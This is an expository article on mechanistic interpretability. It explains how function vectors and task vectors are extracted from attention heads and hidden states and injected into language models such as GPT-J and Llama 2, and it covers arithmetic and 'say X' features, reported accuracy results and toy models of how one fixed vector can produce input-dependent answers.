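# Features that encode operations in language models: function vectors, arithmetic features and "say X" features

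## What does it mean for a feature to encode an operation rather than a property?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. It computes each piece using long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually study features, which are parts of the model's internal activity, usually directions in a space of many dimensions, that each seem to have one meaning or role. Researchers label most features with a property of the text, such as "French" or "about Texas". Other features are more naturally described by what they make the model do, such as give the opposite of a word, add nine, name a capital city or steer a line of verse towards a rhyme. Whether these features differ in kind from the rest is an open question, and the loose definition of "feature" makes it harder to answer.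 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information within each position. Both parts add their output to the vector they find and leave the rest of it alone. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

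h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP and a(ℓ,j) the output of the jth attention head. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can isolate one contribution, average it over many prompts, or add it to the stream somewhere else. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads in each, so 448 heads write to its stream.

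After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the model selects the next token using these probabilities.

Transformers can also pick up a rule from a few examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow", to borrow the illustration that Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use. Nobody has stated the rule. This is in-context learning, and a prompt that holds only the query, with no examples, is a zero-shot prompt. Comparing the two is a good way to catch an operation on its own, because the examples add information about what to do with the query. (Less conveniently, they also add information about what the answers tend to look like.)

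### How researchers find features

The obvious place to look for meaning is the single neuron, and it mostly disappoints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A plausible reason is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each of them over many neurons. On that view a feature is a direction, and the activity x of a layer at any moment is roughly a sum of a few such directions:

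x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these directions. Its encoder computes the strengths from x, and its decoder rebuilds x from the strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so that most features are zero most of the time. Bricken's team extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they examined most closely.

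A transcoder has nearly the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a computation rather than reconstruct its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Every transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream when it does. The two directions can represent quite different things, which makes transcoders attractive for finding features that encode operations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

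Neither method supplies labels, so people add them afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues find it easy to label input features, which are common in early layers and fire on particular tokens, and output features, which are common in late layers and promote particular tokens. For the more abstract features in the middle of a model, they look at the contexts where the feature fires, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and the other features it connects to. A label based on what activates a feature will tend to sound like a property, while one based on what the feature does to the output will tend to sound like an operation. Some of the apparent difference between properties and operations may therefore come from which evidence the labeler used.

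### How researchers test a label

A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, or turns a feature up or down, while the model runs. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another.

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is a very clear example of a feature that encodes a property. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the team set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. They also held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a plain list of numbers, to see whether the output changed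 as expected from the feature's label. Even this feature affects the output by raising the scores of Arabic characters, so an effect on the next token cannot be what separates an operation from a property.

Hendel and colleagues provide a good example of patching. They run a model on a prompt with examples of a task, copy the state at the final arrow from an intermediate layer, and insert it at the arrow of a second prompt that contains a new query and no examples. If the model then performs the task, the copied state must carry information about the task, because nothing else in the second run does.

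A recurring weakness of interventions in this literature is that they show what a vector can cause only at the strength the experimenter chose, which is sometimes several times greater than any the model produces on its own.

### "France" and "capital of"

A model given the prompt "France →" might contain three relevant vectors. The France vector is active whenever the text mentions France. Adding the capital-of vector makes the model answer "Paris" after France and "Tokyo" after Japan. The say-Paris vector raises the score of "Paris" whatever the input. The capital-of and say-Paris vectors give the same answer on "France →", but they can be distinguished on "Japan →", where the capital-of vector leads to "Tokyo" and the say-Paris vector still favors "Paris".

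Call a feature like the France vector a property feature: its activity reports something true of the input. Call a feature like the capital-of vector an operation feature: it stands for a mapping or an act, and its effect is best described by what it makes the model do. The operand is the item to which the operation applies, here the country. Three questions then sort any candidate:

1. What makes it active?
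2. What does it change downstream?
3. Does that change depend on the operand?

The first two follow Bricken and colleagues, who want to be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what it does, and want the two interpretations to agree. The third identifies operations.

| Vector | What makes it active | What it changes downstream | Does the change depend on the operand? |
|---|---|---|---|
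| France | Any mention of France | Gives later layers France to work with: "Paris" if the text wants a capital, "French" if it wants a language | It supplies the operand; the result varies with the operation |
| Capital of | Examples or wording that call for a capital | Moves the answer from a country to its capital | Yes: "Paris" for France, "Tokyo" for Japan |
| Say Paris | Contexts in which "Paris" is a likely next word | Raises the score of "Paris" | No |

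The third question is easy to get wrong, because the model's answer can depend on the operand when the vector's contribution does not. Suppose that after "France →" an unaided model gives "wine" a score of 5, "Paris" 3 and "Tokyo" 0, and that after "Japan →" it gives "sushi" 5, "Tokyo" 3 and "Paris" 0. Now add a vector that raises every capital city by 4. "Paris" comes out on top after France, by 7 to 5, and "Tokyo" comes out on top after Japan by the same margin. To an onlooker the vector has performed the operation. In fact it did the same thing both times, and the model's existing association between each country and its capital did the rest. What needs checking is the change itself:

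change(x) = scores for x with the vector added − scores for x without it

For the capital-boosting vector, this change is the same whether x is France or Japan. For a true capital-of vector, it has to depend on x, with "Paris" gaining more when x is France and "Tokyo" gaining more when x is Japan. The comparison should use scores rather than probabilities, because the softmax makes a constant change in scores look larger in some contexts than in others.

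This confusion could arise in real models. When Todd and colleagues convert their vector for the country-to-capital task directly into tokens, the top five are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, as one would expect if the vector merely boosted capitals. They argue from further experiments that such a boost explains only part of what their vectors do.

Whether a feature can encode an operation also depends on the model's depth, because an operation in the strict sense needs something downstream to carry it out. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, almost nothing lies between a feature and the scores, and each feature changes the scores by a roughly fixed amount per unit of activity, so a feature there can hardly pass the third test. Todd and colleagues say that their vectors do not perform a task directly but trigger a procedure elsewhere in the model, much as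 a program can hold a reference to a function without holding its code. So "the vector turns France into Paris" is shorthand, and the knowledge that Paris is the capital is presumably stored in the weights.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, provides an example similar to the toy case. It completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a cross-layer transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features they labelled "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" stayed largely the same, and the model named the capitals of other states. Replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".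 The operand (the state) and the request for a capital are therefore separable in this model, at least on this prompt.

Yet no single group in that list behaves like the capital-of vector. The "capital" group promotes "say a capital", which seems to boost a class of answers, and the model settles on a particular city only when the "Texas" group is also active. The example is also favourable, because the team reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried and presents the successes.

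### The candidates

Several kinds of unit arguably encode operations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding the country-to-capital vector makes GPT-J continue "When you think of Netherlands," with Amsterdam instead of tulips, windmills and cheese. A task vector, as Hendel and colleagues define it, is the hidden state that a model forms after reading the examples in a prompt. Patching it into a new prompt transfers the task.

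"Task vector" also has an older meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), define it as the weights of a model after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. That vector has one entry per weight and changes the model permanently, whereas the hidden state that Hendel's team describes has one entry per dimension of the residual stream and lasts for a single run. Hendel's team knew the name was taken and reused it because the motivation was similar. Both meanings are still in use. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is about hidden states, and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) is about weights. From here on, "task vector" always means a hidden state.

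Some arithmetic features may also encode operations. In a model computing 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found add features, which respond to one operand ("add something ending in 9"), and lookup table features, which respond to a combination of operands (one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9). The lookup table features feed sum features, which respond to a property of the result, such as a final digit of 5. An add feature is an odd hybrid by the standards of the toy case, since it has one operand built in and needs the other as input.

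"Say X" features, such as "say Austin" and "say a capital", mainly raise the probability of a particular output or class of outputs. Planning features stand for a word the model has not yet written. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing these features changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

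## How is a function vector extracted, and what happens when it is injected?

Todd and colleagues found function vectors while looking for where a model stores the task it learns from examples in a prompt. In a crude first test, they averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate antonyms, then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model read a prompt with no examples. GPT-J produced the right antonym only 24.3% of the time, but this suggests that the average contains the task along with a lot of irrelevant material. The rest of their method is designed to remove that material.

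They narrowed the search to attention heads, because whatever the model learns from the examples has to travel from there to the last token.

### The procedure on one antonym prompt

The procedure needs two versions of every prompt. A clean prompt lists ten correct pairs and then a query. Shortened to three pairs, it might read "hot → cold, early → late, full → empty, small →". (The default template uses "Q:" and "A:" instead of arrows.) A shuffled-label prompt keeps the same words but scrambles the answers, as in "hot → empty, early → cold, full → late, small →". The model can still infer what kind of words the answers are, but can no longer infer the rule.

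Extraction and injection then go as follows.

1. Run GPT-J on the clean prompt and record what each of its 448 heads writes at the last token. Do this for 100 antonym prompts with different words, all of which the model answers correctly, and average each head's output. Anything specific to "small" mostly washes out, and what the prompts have in common remains.
2. Run the model on the shuffled prompt and note the probability of the correct answer, "big". Suppose it is 0.10.
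3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with that head's antonym average. Suppose the probability of "big" rises to 0.15. The head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is the difference, 0.05.
4. Repeat step 3 for every head, with 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and average each head's effects. The result is the head's average indirect effect, or AIE.
5. Take the ten heads with the highest AIE and add up their antonym averages. The sum is the antonym function vector.
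6. Run the model on "small →" alone, and add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token after layer 9. If the method works, the model's top prediction is "big".

In symbols, the average indirect effect of a head a is

AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σₚ ( f(p | a := āₜ)[y] − f(p)[y] )

where T is the set of tasks, P̃ₜ the set of shuffled prompts for task t, and āₜ the head's average output on clean prompts for that task. f(p)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y after prompt p, and the notation a := āₜ means that the average has replaced the head's own output. With A for the set of chosen heads, the function vector and its injection are

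vₜ = Σ āₜ over the heads a in A

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + vₜ

The AIE averages over tasks, so the same ten heads supply every function vector in GPT-J. The antonym vector differs from the capitals vector only in those heads' outputs. The influential heads are also fairly consistent when each task is examined separately. On prompts with examples, these heads attend most strongly to the example answers ("cold", "late" and "empty" in the prompt above).

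Each head has only a small effect on its own. The largest AIE is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The team chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks starts to plateau around that number. They used more heads for larger models, up to 100 in the largest.

The function vector sums the average outputs of ten heads in layers 8 to 24 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Six of these heads come after layer 9, where the team injects the sum, so the contribution of the head in layer 24 enters the residual stream fifteen layers early. Todd and colleagues justify this by arguing that neighbouring layers share a common space, but that argument is weaker for layers 9 and 24 than for layers 9 and 11. They also tried adding each head's average at the head's own layer. This worked about as well overall, though it did a little worse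 on translation into French and better on past tenses.

### Accuracy with and without the vector

The team tested five open models, from GPT-J up to the largest Llama 2, on more than 40 tasks. The main results come from six of these: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting a verb in the past tense and making a noun plural. A model is counted as correct if its top prediction is the first token of the right answer.

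| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are percentages of the queries that each model already answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Including the other queries hardly changed accuracy. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the largest Llama 2.

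The zero-shot results are better evidence than the shuffled ones, because the shuffled setting is easier. Ten examples with shuffled answers still indicate roughly what an answer looks like, and the model gets between a third and a half of the queries right without an injected vector. In GPT-J, simply injecting the average of the whole state reaches 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts.

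Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the vector is 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses. The vector has little effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and identifying the sport a person plays.

A stricter test of portability uses ordinary sentences instead of the question-and-answer format. The team took sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually", replaced x with a query word, and added the vector at the last token and at every token the model then generated. They counted a success if the right answer appeared within a few tokens. Across five sentences, GPT-J gave the antonym at most 2.7% of the time without the vector and between 46.0% and 67.7% of the time with it. In a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, the model began a normal definition without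 the antonym vector but defined the word as "divorce" with it.

For some tasks, success depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The past-tense vector succeeds 67.2% of the time after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' and 16.1% of the time after "When I think of x, I usually". The French vector sometimes makes GPT-J continue the whole sentence in French after translating the single word. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the task in the examples, but it may be partly because they keep adding the vector at each new token.

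### The layers where injection works

The figures above come from injecting the vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. In tests of every layer, accuracy was highest when the vector was injected in the early and middle layers, and it fell sharply about two thirds of the way through (after layer 48 in the largest Llama 2). All three sizes of Llama 2 show this pattern, but in GPT-J accuracy varies less between layers on tasks that only require picking an item out of the prompt.

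The vector's weaker effect when injected near the output suggests that later layers have to process it before it produces an answer. If it merely raised the scores of likely answers, injecting it near the output should work at least as well as injecting it earlier.

### Adding vectors to compose tasks

If function vectors stand for operations, it would be good to know whether adding two of them combines the operations. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France), name the capital of the first (Rome) or name the capital of the last (Paris). They extracted vectors for the first three tasks and built the fourth by arithmetic:

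v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

They then repeated this with seven other transformations in place of "capital". The table shows the fraction of lists answered correctly for six of the eight transformations, without filtering for queries the model can already answer. "Examples" is a normal prompt with ten examples, "direct" is a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task, and "sum" is the vector built by arithmetic.

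| Task on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: direct | Llama 2 70B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
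| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On the capital task in GPT-J, the sum scores almost twice as high as a prompt with ten worked examples. In GPT-J the sum also does better than the directly extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, and in the largest Llama 2 it never does worse. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is an exception, since its sum scores only 0.37 on capitals against 0.73 for the direct vector. Translation fails nearly everywhere, but the direct vector is also weak there, so addition is probably not the main cause.

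The experiment tests whether one shift, from the first item to the last, carries over to eight transformations. Rearranged, the formula takes a vector for the first item and adds v(last, copy) − v(first, copy), which is the same difference for all eight tasks. The shift often carries over, which supports the team's suggestion that selecting a word and transforming it involve separate mechanisms. The experiment is narrower than "function vectors compose" suggests, because it gives no evidence about combining two transformations, such as taking the antonym of a word and then translating it into French.

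### Moving a whole hidden state instead

Hendel and colleagues found much the same phenomenon at the same time by a simpler route. They start from the idea that a model learning from examples S and answering a query x might work in two stages:

answer = f(x; θ(S))

First the model compresses the examples into a vector θ that does not depend on the query. Then it applies the rule that θ encodes to the query, without using the examples again. The transformer architecture does not require this separation, since every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the experiment has to impose it and test whether the model remains accurate.

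*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* ends the prompt with a dummy query, as in "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", so that the task vector θ doesn't depend on the real query, "corn". θ is the state at the last arrow after some layer L. The paper patches θ into the same layer while the model runs on "corn →" alone. The later layers can still read "corn" from its own position, but the prompt no longer contains any examples.

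They tested this on 18 tasks and seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, choosing the layer L for each model on a separate set of queries. The best layer was always an intermediate one. With the task vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they have with examples in the prompt, while without examples or the vector they reached only 10–20%. Blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query led to poor performance.

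A second experiment puts the examples and the vector in conflict. The prompt demonstrates one task while the team inserts the task vector for another. When the prompt asks for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector comes from a task of converting letters to upper case, the model gives the upper-case letter 77% of the time. For first and last items of a list the figure is 78%, and for two verb forms it is 95%. The later layers could in principle go back to the examples and recover the original task, but they mostly don't. (There are only three such pairs, so this should not bear too much weight.)

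The vectors also look stable across prompts. In one of the smaller models, the team made 50 vectors for each task using different examples and dummy queries, and each task's vectors formed their own cluster.

Both procedures take a vector from the last token of a prompt with examples, insert it in the middle layers at the last token of a prompt without examples, and check whether the model performs the task. Hendel and colleagues take the complete state from a single prompt and overwrite the existing state with it, whereas Todd and colleagues take averages from a few heads and add them to the existing state, which keeps everything the model has already computed about the query.

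Todd and colleagues added the averaged state to an existing state in GPT-J and got a zero-shot score of only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues replaced the existing state instead and reported high accuracies, which suggests that the choice of intervention matters a lot and that the low score is weak evidence against whole-state methods. The head-based method identifies more precisely where the task information comes from. Neither team explains how the model turns the vector into an answer, a gap that Hendel and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. They also study only one-token answers and warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

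Later work on whole-state vectors has mostly extended the extraction method. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* notes that the vectors are more effective when they pool states from several layers and several arrow tokens, and that they also arise in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data.

### Do models rely on these heads?

Injection shows that the output of a few heads can make a model perform a task, but not whether the model depends on those heads when it has examples to learn from. It might instead rely on induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes it as the next token, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already argued that such heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, well beyond literal copying.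 The two kinds of head overlap somewhat, since three of the ten heads behind GPT-J's function vectors also show the attention pattern of an induction head on repeated random text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on how strongly it attends like an induction head on repeated random tokens, and on its average indirect effect. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. The two scores are still correlated, and in most models function vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

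That correlation can make the results of an ablation experiment misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy on prompts with examples fell. But some of those heads also contribute to function vectors. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads and disabled only the remaining induction heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they disabled heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

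I think the comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures how much they help on prompts with examples, whereas the induction score measures an attention pattern on random text.

 Yin and Steinhardt reduce the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others.

They also attribute the opposite conclusion in earlier work to how the 2022 paper measured in-context learning, which was by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks with scale. Getting better at predicting a long document and learning a rule from ten examples are apparently different abilities.

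Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### Better ways to choose the heads

Calculating the average indirect effect takes a lot of compute. For GPT-J, it takes about 200,000 separate runs of the model (448 heads × 25 prompts × 18 tasks). The method also tests each head alone, so it may overlook heads that matter only in combination. Two papers from 2026 offer alternatives that need less compute.

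In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) choose heads using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's answer and divides credit for it among the components that contributed. One forward and one backward pass score all the heads at once. Their prompts contain a written instruction instead of examples, and they pick the heads through which the most credit flows to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". On three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this was about 500 times faster than computing the average indirect effect and raised zero-shot accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points.

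The new method is more accurate only when one set of heads has to serve every task. In that setting, the older method, which selects heads by their average indirect effect, could barely reproduce translation or capitalisation. When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, the older method did about as well as the new one. The new method also needs a person to mark the task-defining words in each instruction.

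When injecting the vector, they also tried adding each head's average at its own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer. This improved accuracy in every model, by up to 15.6 points. Todd and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods in GPT-J, so the benefit may depend on the model or on the use of instructions.

Of 41 wrong answers on the antonym task, 26 were either synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" where "evil" was expected, or fragments like "un-" that could begin a valid antonym. Accuracy figures in this literature that score only the first token against a single correct answer therefore understate what a function vector does.

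Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, avoid shuffled prompts altogether. They estimate what a head would write at a given token if it behaved as it does on average over a large body of text. For prompts that end in a colon, they subtract this expectation from what the head writes on average at the end of the task prompts:

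deviation = average output at ":" on task prompts − expected output at ":" on ordinary text

The heads with the longest deviation vectors are the ones whose behaviour the task changes most. Finding them takes one forward pass per prompt, and the deviations can replace the raw averages when building the function vector. Without the subtraction, heads that write large vectors for reasons unrelated to the task rank higher. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, accuracy on capitals then falls to zero.

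On GPT-J, the method selects four to seven of the original ten heads, depending on the task, and these do as well as all ten on all three tasks tested. On Gemma-2-2B the results are much more mixed. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for both ways of choosing heads and both ways of building the vector.

| Task | AIE heads, raw averages | AIE heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, raw averages | Mean-field heads, deviations |
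|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Present to past | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Adler and colleagues describe their selection method as comparable to the original. That is fair for GPT-J but generous for Gemma, where the method fails completely on capitals and currencies. It does clearly better on past tenses and translation. On every task, combining the heads from one method with the vector construction from the other gives the best score or ties for it. The team does not explain this result. They also find that injecting at each head's own layer works better in Gemma, by about 13 points on average, which agrees with Pham and colleagues.

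In Gemma, the two methods of choosing heads share only two or three heads out of ten. The average indirect effect selects heads from layers 12 to 15, and the mean-field method selects them from layers 6 to 9. Yet both sets work well on antonyms. Pham and colleagues likewise found that mostly different sets of heads can trigger the same task. Several vectors, built from different heads, can therefore trigger the same operation, so it is probably a mistake to speak of a single antonym vector in a model.

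In a small enough model, the same method no longer produces an operation. When Adler and colleagues injected the deviation vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but it named the right one only once, by luck.

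## How can one fixed vector produce a different answer for each input?

When function vectors work, adding the antonym vector after "hot" makes a model answer "cold", and adding the same vector after "big" makes it answer "small". The extraction procedure averages over many queries, so the difference between the two answers has to come from the rest of the model.

### What a linear model could do with the vector

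Suppose that all the layers after the injection were linear, so that together they multiplied the state h by a fixed matrix M and added a constant c. Then

scores without the vector = Mh + c

scores with the vector = M(h + v) + c = Mh + c + Mv

The change is Mv, which does not depend on h, so the vector would raise and lower the scores of the same words by the same amounts after every input.

A constant shift of this kind can pass for an operation, as the capital-boosting vector did earlier, but only up to a point. Write s(cold | hot) for the unaided score of "cold" after "hot", and b(cold) for the amount the vector adds to "cold". To get the right antonym in both directions, the shift has to satisfy

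s(cold | hot) + b(cold) > s(hot | hot) + b(hot)

s(hot | cold) + b(hot) > s(cold | cold) + b(cold)

Adding the two lines cancels every b:

s(cold | hot) + s(hot | cold) > s(hot | hot) + s(cold | cold)

So a constant shift, whatever its size, can produce both opposites only if the model without the shift already gives them a higher total score across the two prompts than it gives the repeated words.

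Real transformers can do better because their later layers are not linear. The hidden units of an MLP apply a nonlinear function to their input, so their response to v can depend on what else is in the state. Attention can also make the effect of v depend on the input. A head's attention to each token is set by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the others, so adding v at the last token can redirect the head towards the operand. The head's output then depends on the operand, even though v is the same for every input. Han et al.'s *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes a similar division of labour in models with up to 70 billion parameters, which learn separate encodings for different tasks and "conditional decoding algorithms" that use them.

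### Four hidden units that are enough

A very small MLP shows how this can work. It handles two operands ("hot" and "big") and two tasks (antonym and comparative). Each operand and each task has its own number in the state, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each of the four hidden units computes

ReLU(operand + task − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit raises the score of one word by its own value.

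| Input | hot, antonym: raises "cold" | hot, comparative: raises "hotter" | big, antonym: raises "small" | big, comparative: raises "bigger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, no task | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| hot + antonym vector | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| big + antonym vector | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
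| hot + comparative vector | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 |
| big + comparative vector | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |

Each unit fires only when its operand and its task are both present. The antonym vector always changes the state in the same way, by turning one number from 0 to 1, but it adds a point to "cold" after "hot" and to "small" after "big". Without the ReLU, the vector would add a point to both "cold" and "small" after either word, which is again a constant shift.

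The selectivity also depends on the vector's strength. If an experimenter injects it at k times its normal strength, with k at least 1, then after "hot" the "cold" unit gives k and the "small" unit gives k − 1. At ten times normal strength, the units give 10 and 9, so the vector does little more than boost antonyms in general. Experiments that amplify a vector may therefore make an operation look less selective than it is.

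This design needs a separate unit for every pair of operand and task, so 1,000 words and 40 tasks would require 40,000 units. Real models presumably share units between pairs.

### When adding a vector is enough

Some tasks may not need any interaction between the vector and the operand. In word2vec, an early method of representing words as vectors, subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Poland" gives a point close to "Warsaw". According to *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that language models solve factual-recall tasks by similar arithmetic, combining a task vector with the residual stream. If the offset from country to capital is the same for every country, adding one fixed vector to any country gives its capital.

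With a linear readout, adding a fixed vector changes each word's score by the same amount for every input. The vector raises the scores of capitals relative to countries, and "Warsaw" beats "Paris" after "Poland" because the state for Poland was already closer to Warsaw. Vector arithmetic therefore works where the model's geometry already pairs each operand with its answer. It cannot swap two words x and y, because an offset d that satisfies both x + d = y and y + d = x must be zero.

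Hernandez and colleagues (2023) considered a more flexible form, an affine map:

answer ≈ W · operand + b

They derived W and b from a first-order approximation of the model. According to the summary in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the map fitted well for a subset of relations. An affine map can swap "hot" and "cold", for instance, by sending each operand to (hot + cold) − operand. It fails when the answer depends on a combination of properties that no weighted sum can express, such as whether exactly one of two things is true.

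An affine map for each relation does not make the whole model linear. "Capital of" has one matrix W and "currency of" has another, so changing the relation means changing the matrix, which adding a vector to a linear system cannot do.

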